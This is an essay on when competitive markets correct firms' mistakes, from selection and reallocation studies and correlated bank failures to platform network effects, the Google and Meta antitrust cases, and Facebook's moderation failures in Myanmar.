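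The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a market can weed out mistakes even if nobody in it understands them. He imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. Drivers on the other roads soon run out of gas. An observer might call the remaining drivers wise, though they were lucky. If the gas stations moved to another road, different drivers would get through, even though none of them had changed course. Firms that happen to suit their market survive in the same way, and others copy them.

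This kind of selection works only if firms differ. Suppose that each firm's market share grows at a rate equal to the gap between its quality, *qᵢ*, and the market average, *q̄*. If *sᵢ* is the firm's share, average quality then improves at the rate

Σ *sᵢ*(*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²,

which is the variance of quality. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved a similar result for natural selection in 1930. If two firms split the market and one is 10% better than the other, average quality at first rises by 0.25% a year. If the gap is 20%, it rises by 1% a year. If all firms make the same choice the rate is zero, however many firms there are.

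### Schumpeter's case for temporary dominance

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with market power drive progress better than many small competitors would. Developing a new product is expensive and often fails, so companies need the prospect of unusually high profits to attempt it. A dominant firm earns those profits until someone else's new product displaces it. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter called this process "Creative Destruction" and described it as the essential fact about capitalism.

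Munger (2025), in *To Manage Platforms, We Must Abandon the Idea of “Perfect” Competition*, gives the modern example of Walmart, which many people feared would drive out small shops and then raise its prices. Prices kept falling instead, and Amazon grew into a rival of similar size. Law & Liberty's *Big Tech and the Regressive Project of the Neo-Brandeisians* argues that a credible threat that new firms will enter its market can discipline a dominant company as much as existing rivals do. It adds that the price of American mobile data fell by almost 90% between 2010 and 2017 while the industry became more concentrated. Faster networks would probably have cut that price anyway, so the example shows only that concentration did not prevent the fall.

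In 1962 Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to doubt that dominant firms replace their own products quickly. If a monopolist earns 100 a year from an old product and would earn 150 from a better one, it gains only 50 by switching. A newcomer that took over the market would gain all 150. The same reasoning applies to a flawed product that still makes money. Schumpeter also did not say how quickly newcomers would displace dominant firms. Apple and Samsung overtook Nokia's phones within a few years, but the steel company that Brandeis criticized still had more than half its market after nine years of decline.

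### How much do markets replace bad firms?

Hayek remarked that managers with the same equipment can produce at very different costs. Chad Syverson found that, on average within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Such gaps often last for years. Part of the difference may come from prices, since researchers usually measure output by revenue, but the gap would be much smaller if the market quickly removed badly run plants.

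Economists have also tried to calculate how much productivity growth comes from better firms replacing worse ones. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001) split productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1992 into three sources. About 60% came from improvement inside existing plants, 18% from business shifting toward the more productive ones, and 22% from new plants replacing those that closed. In a later study of shops in the 1990s, they attributed nearly all productivity growth to more productive new stores displacing weaker ones.

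Surviving firms aren't always efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied eleven simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice, for which they could measure physical output separately from price. Plants survived because they were profitable, and strong local demand helped them more than efficiency did. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones but charged less, which made them look less efficient in studies based on revenue. Competition therefore removes mistakes that lose money, but a harmful decision that raises profits can last.

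In *The Reallocation Myth*, Hsieh and Klenow think these calculations exaggerate the role of replacement. They imagine two firms that each make two of an economy's four equally important products. If one product improves by 8%, total output rises by 2%. If the firm that already makes the product improves it, 2% of jobs move between firms. If the rival improves it and takes it over, 26% of jobs move. Since most American companies grow or shrink only modestly over five years, they infer that most progress comes from firms improving their own products. They attribute 27% of growth between 1976 and 1986 to firms taking over one another's products, and 19% between 2003 and 2013.

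*The Impact of Plant-Level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress* reaches nearly the opposite result. It attributes 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points of the 2.2% average yearly growth in American manufacturing between 1976 and 1996 to the movement of resources between plants. Its calculation measures what the economy gained when labor and capital moved to uses that buyers valued more, while the other calculation identifies who made each improvement. Replacement clearly happens, but its share of growth depends heavily on the definition.

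Hsieh and Klenow note that even the low estimate may understate the effect of competition, because firms may improve their own products out of fear of losing them to competitors. They also found that better allocation of resources accounted for about a third of China's manufacturing productivity growth between 1998 and 2007. About two fifths of that contribution came from the shrinking role of state-owned firms. Competition seems to have the most mistakes to correct where a government has long protected bad firms.

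This process has slowed in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues report that the rate at which jobs move between businesses has fallen for decades, with the decline speeding up since 2000 and spreading to every sector. Hsieh and Klenow calculate that the decline in creative destruction accounts for only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points of the 1.8-point slowdown in annual growth.

### Competition and management

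Competition might also improve management. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and score them on 18 practices, such as how they tracked problems on the factory floor. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms had performed. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak, and where a family had passed control to its eldest son. The correlation with competition does not prove that competition improves management, since well-run firms may also attract or drive out rivals.

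A randomized trial in Indian textile companies shows how costly bad management can be. According to PEDL (2017), a research program on private firms in low-income countries, consultants whose work cost about $250,000 per firm raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year. Many owners had not heard of the management practices the consultants introduced or doubted that they would be profitable, and tariffs on imported cloth protected the firms from foreign rivals that used those practices.

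It is harder to show that competition itself improves management. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* using English public hospitals. The British government decides which of these hospitals close, and governments rarely close one in a district where the ruling party expects a tight election. Politically marginal areas therefore keep more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. They found that one extra rival raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after heart attacks.

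An earlier period of competition in the same health service had the opposite effect. In the 1990s English hospitals competed for contracts on price, and the buyers could see waiting times but not death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that hospitals with more competitors cut their waiting times, but more of their heart attack patients died. By the time of the later study, the government had fixed most prices, so hospitals competed on quality.

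### Costs that buyers cannot see or do not pay

Many buyers, like the English patients, cannot easily judge quality. George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden quality can make a market favor the worse product. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half are worth $5,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will then pay about $7,500, so owners of good cars keep them and only bad cars remain for sale. Reputation is a partial remedy. Munger argues that a market of many small sellers is the worst kind when trust is a serious problem, because a large company has a brand to protect.

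Customers may also be happy with a product that harms other people. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators. They replaced gases that had poisoned people in their homes, so buyers had good reason to prefer them and rival manufacturers to adopt them. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A family that switched to a refrigerator without them would have been no better protected than its neighbors. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase the chemicals down.

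### The bet that the banks shared

American banks once kept the mortgages they made, and a local slump could ruin a local lender. By the mid-2000s, lenders sold most of their mortgages, and investment firms pooled loans from across the country and sold shares in the pools. Banks believed that spreading their risks had made them safer. The shares looked safe as long as house prices did not fall everywhere at once, but prices fell nationally by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

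Thousands of separate investors relied on the same few credit-rating companies to judge these securities, so one company's error misled many of them at once. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave its top rating to one complex type because it estimated that about 0.12% would default within five years, but about 28% did.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. Governments then put public money into many of the largest banks. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and most of the people who lost their jobs had never bought a mortgage security.

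Fraud and bonuses for risky lending contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, but much of it seems to have come from honest error. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that bank chief executives generally held on to their own bank's shares through the crash and lost heavily. They also found that banks whose chief executives had more to lose did no better.

In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues explained how a banking system can become fragile even when each bank is careful. In their model, each bank divides its money among several assets that occasionally suffer very large losses, independently of one another. A bank fails if its total loss passes a limit. Each bank is usually safest if it spreads its money evenly over all the assets, but if every bank does so, they all hold the same mixture and the losses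 that ruin one bank ruin them all.

In a hypothetical example, two banks can invest in two assets. In a given year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 60%. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its money. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, a bank fails if its asset suffers either loss. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the assets, both banks fail when either asset loses 60% or both assets lose 30%.

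| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 11% | 3.0% |
| At least one bank fails | 21% | 3.0% |
| Both banks fail | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Splitting the money is better for each bank and the people who rely on it, but worse for the country if both banks failing does more than about eleven times as much damage as one failing. The effect grows with the number of banks. With five banks and five such assets, each bank's risk of failure falls from 11% to 0.4%, but the chance that all five fail together rises from about 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 250.

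Sah's investor gained by dividing a fortune among managers who decided separately, whereas these banks each spread their own money so widely that their decisions were no longer separate. Beale and colleagues conclude that when joint failures are especially costly, regulators should want banks to diversify in different ways. *Inefficient Diversification* reaches a similar result using a model in which banks lose money when they have to sell off assets, and warns that financial innovations that make diversification easier may do harm.

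Banks have little reason to differ from one another unless someone makes them. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a government is likely to rescue banks that fail together, so a bank is safer making the same mistakes as the others. A bank that becomes more like the others also raises the risk for all of them and is not charged for the increase. Managers may also have a personal motive because, as John Maynard Keynes observed in 1931, people rarely blame a banker who is ruined in the conventional way, alongside everyone else.

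Regulation can also make firms more alike. European insurers have to use approved risk models, which only a few companies supply. *A simulation of the insurance industry* found that when simulated insurers relied on fewer models, more insurers defaulted and the industry earned less.

### Too large to fail

A market corrects mistakes partly by letting firms close. From 2008 to 2013, 489 American banks failed. Most were small, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually sold them to other banks over a weekend, with little effect on anyone but their owners. The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, by contrast, froze lending around the world, and governments were unwilling to risk another.

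Expecting a rescue encourages further mistakes. Suppose a bank's owners have $10 billion in it, and the bank can make a bet that has an even chance of gaining $15 billion or losing $30 billion. On average the bet loses $7.5 billion. But the owners cannot lose more than their $10 billion, so for them it gains $2.5 billion on average. Ordinarily the bank's lenders would bear the other $20 billion of the loss, so they would charge more or refuse to lend. If they expect the government to repay them, they have no reason to object.

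### What a market needs in order to correct mistakes

A competitive market can be expected to limit and correct mistakes when it meets these conditions:

1. *Customers have real alternatives.* At least one rival has to have chosen differently and have room for the people who leave. The blog post *Many Hands Become Invisible* adds that customers of a few large private firms lack even the political remedies that citizens have against a public monopoly.
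2. *Switching is cheap.* Rules can help with this. Since 2003 American mobile phone customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change companies.
3. *Customers can see quality in time to act on it.* Diners can judge a restaurant in one evening, but workers may need thirty years to find out that their pension fund was badly run.
4. *Firms choose independently.* Ten banks that use the same risk model give little more protection than one.
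5. *The people who suffer the harm are able to leave.* A buyer can punish a seller, but neighbors, taxpayers and people not yet born usually cannot.

Restaurants in a large city come close to meeting all five conditions. The American mortgage market of 2006 easily met the first, with thousands of lenders, but failed the last three.

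## Why platform markets concentrate decisions, and how much competition remains

Dominant platforms often don't meet the first two conditions for a market that corrects mistakes, which are real alternatives and easy switching. A diner who dislikes a restaurant can eat somewhere else tomorrow, but someone who dislikes Facebook's rules may find that no other service has her relatives, old classmates and neighborhood group.

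### Why one platform tends to win

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when users want to reach one another, as on a messaging app, and indirect when one group attracts another, as on Amazon, where shoppers come for the sellers and sellers come for the shoppers.

A simple model shows when network effects leave room for only one firm. Suppose users choose between two equally good services, A and B, once a year. A service that everyone uses is worth *n* to each user, and a service with a share *x* of the users is worth *nx*. Users also have personal preferences, spread evenly from *t* in favor of A to *t* in favor of B. If A's share was *x* last year, its share this year is

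½ + (*n*/*t*)(*x* − ½).

If *n* is smaller than *t*, any lead shrinks and the market returns to an even split, but if *n* is larger, every lead grows. With *n* = 30 and *t* = 20, a service that starts with 55% of users has 57.5% after one year, 61% after two and all of them in the sixth year. Economists call this tipping. A service with a lucky start can win without being better.

A market is less likely to tip toward one platform where tastes differ strongly or where people can easily use several services at once. Many drivers work for both Uber and Lyft. A rider in Chicago gains nothing from drivers in Miami, so a rival can enter one city at a time.

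Scale also favors large platforms. A service that costs $10 billion a year to run costs $100 per user with 100 million users and $10 with a billion. Search engines also learn from what people type and which results they click, so more users mean better results, which attract more users and advertising money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in its antitrust case against Google, cites the trial court's finding that Google trained one ranking signal on thirteen months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. The court also found that a little extra data helps a small search engine much more than a large one, so the advantage probably has limits, but rivals have stayed too small to reach them.

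Default settings matter because many people never change them, and the court found that many users don't know a default exists. About half of American searches went through browsers and phones on which Google had paid to be the default, and another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves. Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and handled about 80% of searches there, compared with about 6% nationally, though people who stay with Edge may also like Bing more than most.

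An experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) suggests that people stay with Google more because they underrate the alternatives than because changing a setting takes effort. When the researchers made Google users on desktop computers actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Most had apparently underrated Bing because they had never tried it. Customers put little pressure on a company to correct its mistakes if they wrongly believe that every other product is worse, even if they can leave.

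### What it costs to leave

Suppose a user has 100 contacts, 90 on platform A and 10 on platform B. Each contact she can reach is worth 1 point to her, and the two platforms are otherwise equally good, so A is worth 90 points to her and B is worth 10. A's quality can therefore fall by up to 80 points, through bad rules, more advertising or a careless redesign, before she would gain by switching on her own.

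If *m* of her 90 contacts on A moved with her, A would have 90 − *m* of her contacts and B would have 10 + *m*. A's margin would fall to 80 − 2*m*, which reaches zero when forty contacts move. If everyone left A, she could reach all 100 people on B and be better off than when she started. But nobody can easily organize such a move, because each of the forty has a different set of contacts who would also have to move.

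Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) measured this trap among American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their peers kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Heavy use of a platform is therefore weak evidence that its users are happy with the company's decisions.

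People can also use both platforms. With two apps, the user in the example can reach all 100 contacts, and B has a chance to grow. But if she dropped A, she would still lose 90 of those contacts, and she may also lose years of photographs or an audience that followed her. A seller who leaves a marketplace usually loses the customer reviews that made strangers trust him.

Some platforms offer much more than contacts. If only a fifth of what the user values on A comes from people she knows, and the rest is video from strangers that B supplies equally well, the margin shrinks from 80 to 16. This difference became central to the government's case against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

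### Who decides inside the company

Many technology founders keep control of their companies by holding shares with extra votes. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns almost all of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares and every one of them has ten votes, his share of the votes is

10*f*/(1 + 9*f*).

Mark Zuckerberg keeps a majority of Meta's votes as long as he owns more than one share in eleven, or about 9.1%. According to the 2025 proxy statement, which Meta sent to shareholders before they voted, he held about 61% of the votes. He owned less than 15% of the stock. In 2019 about two thirds of the votes from outside shareholders supported appointing an independent chairman, but the proposal failed because he voted against it.

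Founders' control varies at other large platforms. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025, so they could outvote everyone else if they agreed, though neither is its chief executive. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went further than Meta and sold the public shares with no votes. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, holds roughly a tenth of its shares. Their boards can dismiss a chief executive without a founder's consent.

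Founder control should widen the range of outcomes, as it did at the large American firms still run by their founders in the 1990s. It also removes one of the few outside checks on a platform's leader. Shareholders with enough votes could replace a leader who keeps making mistakes, but Meta's outside shareholders cannot. Giving them more votes would still leave one company making the decisions for its platform. Apple's board can dismiss its chief executive, but Apple still has one set of rules for its app store, and shareholders may be content with rules that annoy users but raise profits.

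In *Moderating Monopolies*, the legal scholar Nikolas Guggenberger (2023) applied the argument about mistakes to platforms' decisions about which posts to remove. He wrote that Zuckerberg's ability and integrity had become "single points of failure" for about 240 million Americans on Facebook. He added that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of these decisions, cannot give users another platform to move to.

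### Google in court

American law allows a monopoly that a company earned with a better product, but it forbids a monopolist from protecting its position by improper means. Courts therefore have to decide what market a company is in, whether it dominates that market, and whether it acted improperly to stay dominant.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside results. Google handled 89% of general searches in the United States, including nearly 95% of those on mobile devices, and had 88% of the text advertising market. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that Google's share of searches grew from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year to Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and others to be the default search engine, almost four times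 what it spent on everything else in search.

Mehta found that these contracts kept rivals from getting the users and data they needed. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries itself. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get good placement on people's devices. Investors treated search as a "no fly zone." Mehta also found that the payments gave Apple, one of the few companies able to build a rival, a reason not to try. As evidence of monopoly power in advertising, he noted that Google set prices without considering its competitors' prices and often raised its own by 5% to 15% at a time.

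Google replies that it won because people prefer its product. In its appeal, it argues that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla "sensibly chose" it as the default for the sake of their users, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since Mehta did not think the contracts were the only reason Google kept its monopoly, and Google was already dominant in 2009. But the best search engine should not need to forbid its partners from offering others, and Apple repeatedly asked for more freedom to do so. In 2009 and 2012, Google refused to share advertising revenue unless it remained the exclusive default.

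The appeal also disputes the court's definition of the market. Mehta excluded specialized services such as the travel site Expedia because they complement a general search engine but cannot replace it. Google's share would be lower if Amazon searches for shoes and Expedia searches for flights counted. The narrower market seems more useful for the argument about mistakes, because Expedia doesn't help someone who thinks Google ranks medical websites badly.

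The other Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. When a page loads, the publisher's "ad server" offers the empty space, and an "ad exchange" auctions it to advertisers. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google illegally monopolized both markets for websites on the open web. Google's share was about 91% for ad servers in 2022, and between 54% and 65% for exchanges from 2018 to 2022. She also found that Google had illegally tied the two products, so that publishers needed its ad server to get full use of its exchange. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for the tools that smaller advertisers use to buy space.

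Publishers can't easily switch away from Google's ad software, which most readers have never heard of. If Google misjudges how an auction should work, thousands of news sites may earn less without knowing why.

### Meta in court

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency argued that the company had bought its most dangerous rivals to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking," meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. Snapchat was the only sizable competitor in the market the agency described.

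Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025 because he concluded that it had not proved Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. The law required that proof even if Meta had held a monopoly in 2012 or 2020. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer.

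Boasberg relied on evidence of where people go when they lose access to a service or use it less. When Meta's apps failed worldwide for several hours in October 2021, people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. When India banned TikTok in 2020, its users moved to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Meta's economists also paid thousands of people to use Facebook or Instagram less, and they spent much of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg held that including TikTok alone in the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

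This evidence shows that the apps compete for spare time, but it shows less about whether one can replace another. If the telephone network fails for an evening, people may watch more television, but television doesn't replace phone calls. The FTC maintained that sharing with friends remains a separate need, and it is probably right that a grandmother who left Facebook for TikTok would lose touch with some people. Meta has the stronger argument about how people use its apps now. By its own figures, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), posts from friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's.

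The ruling matters more for some of Meta's mistakes than for others. Meta faces strong pressure not to bore people, because a bored user can open TikTok within seconds. It faces much less pressure over decisions that affect the contacts, groups and accounts people cannot take with them, such as wrongly suspending the account of a small business that finds its customers through Facebook.

Neither company's cases were over in early December 2026.

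| Case | Market | Defendant's share | Trial court's finding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, 2024 | General search | 89% | Illegal monopoly | Both sides are appealing |
| Google search, 2024 | Search text advertising | 88% | Illegal monopoly | Both sides are appealing |
| Google advertising technology, 2025 | Publishers' ad servers | About 91% | Illegal monopoly | Google is contesting the ruling |
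| Google advertising technology, 2025 | Ad exchanges | 54–65% | Illegal monopoly | Google is contesting the ruling |
| Meta, 2025 | Personal social networking | Judge rejected the FTC's definition of the market | No proof of a current monopoly | The FTC is appealing |

The search appeal is the furthest along. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government is also appealing because Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for default positions, as long as the contracts are not exclusive.

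In the advertising case, Brinkema declined in September 2026 to make Google sell its exchange (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The Justice Department then left open the possibility of appealing the decision (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Meanwhile, publishers suing Google separately in New York argued that Google's appeal was no reason to delay their trial (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

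The FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate its Meta case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). American enforcers have so far failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Giants that fell

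MySpace is the usual example of how quickly a network can lose its lead. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought it in 2005 for $580 million, when it was the leading American social network. Facebook passed it in American visitors in 2009, and News Corporation sold it in 2011 for about $35 million.

Facebook avoided the problem of moving everyone at once. It opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread from college to college. At each one, most of a student's friends could join within weeks, which made up for MySpace's much greater size. Facebook would be harder to displace in the same way. MySpace reached about 76 million Americans a month at its peak, while Guggenberger cites 240 million Facebook users. Facebook's users also include many older people who had never belonged to a social network before.

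TikTok got around the problem in another way, by choosing videos from strangers according to what each viewer watches, so a new user can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. It reached a billion monthly users in 2021, three years after merging with Musical.ly, an app already popular with American teenagers. ByteDance, its Chinese owner, reportedly spent almost $1 billion advertising it in 2018. TikTok's success shows that a platform with a strong network is vulnerable to a product that doesn't need one, at least if the challenger can afford to advertise worldwide.

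AI assistants may do the same to search, since people can ask them questions they once typed into Google. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time, and he attributed the drop to AI. Google responded that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true if people searched more through Google's own app.

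The U.S. Department of Justice agrees that AI products are a potential threat to Google. It fears that Google will use profits from its search monopoly to defeat them, for example by paying to be the default assistant on phones. Google already has its own assistant, Gemini, and puts AI answers above its search results. AI assistants also need up-to-date information from the web. OpenAI asked to license Google's search results for ChatGPT in 2024, and Google declined, according to testimony in the search case.

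### Giants that stayed

Money alone has not been enough to displace a dominant platform. Google launched a social network, Google+, in 2011 and promoted it through Gmail and YouTube, but closed the consumer version in 2019. Microsoft spent about $100 billion on search over two decades and ended up with 6% of American queries and 1.3% of those made on mobile devices. Both companies were among the richest in the world and already had hundreds of millions of customers.

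A rival does much better when its users can bring their contacts along. When Mark Zuckerberg's Meta launched Threads, a competitor to Elon Musk's X, in July 2023, people could sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people. Threads had 100 million users within five days. X lost some of its dominance, but many of the people who left it are now subject to Meta's rules, as they already were on Instagram.

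Dominant companies can also buy the firms that might replace them. In a 2008 email that the FTC later quoted in its complaint, Zuckerberg wrote, "It is better to buy than compete." Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion when Instagram had about 30 million users and 13 employees. Nobody can know whether Instagram would have become a serious rival on its own or failed without Facebook's engineers and advertising business.

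### Normal and temporary, or entrenched?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, thinks dominance is how the industry works. ITIF's *Dominant Companies Are Part of the Tech Industry's DNA* (2025) lists ten causes of dominance, including network effects, low costs at large scale, data, and customers' preference for a safe choice. ITIF took seven of them verbatim from ChatGPT as a sample of prevailing opinion. None requires misconduct, though the list includes buying up rivals and lobbying regulators.

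ITIF's better evidence is historical. IBM took well over half the computer industry's revenue in the 1960s and 1970s, and AT&T had a near monopoly on American telephone service. In the 1980s and 1990s, Microsoft and Intel had larger shares of the personal computer market than today's internet companies have of their markets. ITIF says changing technology weakened all of them. It also says the current companies have less power than their predecessors because they compete with one another, as Google and Apple do in smartphones and all of them do in AI.

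The economist Michael Munger gives a reason to welcome large platforms. In *Tomorrow 3.0* (2018), he argues that a platform's real product is a reduction in transaction costs, meaning the trouble of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and trusting a stranger. A platform with everyone on it reduces these costs the most. Splitting it into ten would make each part worse at this, so on this view the competition that matters is the kind Schumpeter described, between today's platform and whatever replaces it. Munger has used Walmart to show that a feared, dominant company can face a new rival.

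Lina Khan, who led the FTC from 2021 to 2025, thinks the dominant platforms do a lot to keep rivals from replacing them. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) she argued that courts focus too narrowly on short-term prices. Investors reward a platform for growth, she wrote, so it can sell at a loss for years to drive out rivals, a strategy that courts wrongly consider irrational. Her best example is Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. After Quidsi refused to be bought by Amazon, Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30% and was on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Quidsi's owners sold to Amazon in 2010. Many of Amazon's competitors also depend on its marketplace, so Amazon can see which products sell and then offer its own versions.

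Tim Wu, a law professor who advised President Biden on competition, puts more blame on the government. By his count in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Facebook had made 67 acquisitions, Amazon 91 and Google 214, with hardly any challenge from regulators. He also disagrees with ITIF about the history of IBM and AT&T, arguing that antitrust pressure led IBM to sell software separately from its machines, which helped create an independent software industry, and that the government's breakup of AT&T opened the telephone network to new businesses. He thinks the government's 1998 case against Microsoft made the company too cautious to crush the young Google.

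Guggenberger criticizes the law for letting platforms use computer crime statutes, intellectual property and enforceable terms of service to stop outsiders from connecting to them. Some of what looks like a natural network effect therefore exists because courts will enforce these barriers.

AT&T is a poor example for ITIF. It dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, and its monopoly ended in 1984 because a settlement with the government split it up. IBM is a better example, since the government dropped its suit in 1982 and small computers did most to weaken the company. Microsoft doesn't support either side very well. It missed the smartphone, as ITIF's account would predict, but Windows is still the most widely used desktop operating system after more than thirty years.

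The Google rulings support Khan and Wu's account of how dominance lasts, because two judges found that the company illegally prolonged its own. The Meta ruling supports ITIF's account, because new technology changed the market before the lawsuit ended. Still, "temporary" dominance in these examples has usually lasted fifteen years or more. Google, for instance, has handled at least 80% of American searches since 2009.

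When a dominant platform loses its lead, another dominant company tends to replace it, as Facebook did when MySpace's users moved there. Users get some protection when a badly run platform loses its lead, much as a country with a single ruler is partly protected because bad rulers eventually leave office.

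## What mistakes at dominant platforms have cost

Guggenberger calls Zuckerberg a single point of failure and assumes that some moderation mistakes are inevitable. Human moderators and automated systems both misjudge posts, often because they miss the context, and he argues that a platform's scale and market power magnify each misjudgment. One of his examples is Facebook's ban on Donald Trump in January 2021, which came when Zuckerberg wanted it, "not earlier and not later." He expects each mistake by a smaller platform to matter less, though he doesn't expect smaller platforms to judge better.

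Platforms often leave up posts they should remove and remove posts they should leave up. Guggenberger cites internal estimates, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Meta said that in December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and that 10% to 20% of these removals may have been mistakes. At 3 million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes a day.

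Scale and market power are different causes of harm, since people can leave a large company that isn't dominant. Even a company with strong competitors can cause widespread harm if many organizations buy the same service from it and all stop working when it fails.

### Rules on content

The most serious case is Facebook in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a crackdown on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts and a military base. About 700,000 people fled, according to the Reuters journalist Stephanie Nebehay. A year later a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). The mission also said that Facebook was the internet for most users in the country, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

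The people who incited hatred in Myanmar committed abuses, but Facebook's part looks more like a mistake, because it had little to gain from the incitement. It had expanded there without hiring enough people who could understand what its users were writing. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of its reviewers spoke Burmese, though millions of people in Myanmar already used the service. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

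Burmese activists had warned Facebook since 2013. In August 2018, when the UN mission published its findings, the company removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's page, according to the Burmese news organization DVB. Facebook had corrected a mistake much faster when Norway's prime minister objected. In September 2016 it deleted her post of a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and it reversed the decision the same day.

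Facebook also paid the consultancy BSR to review its conduct in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control of the review, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which appeared that November. Facebook (2018) accepted the conclusion that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, argued that the review contained less of an admission than news coverage suggested.

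Nobody has measured how much of the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar was caused by Facebook, and discrimination against them began decades before the company existed. The closest measurements come from Germany. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. The difference shrank when those towns lost internet access or Facebook went down. Germany had far more moderators and a working police force, so the effect in Myanmar could have been larger, but that is a guess.

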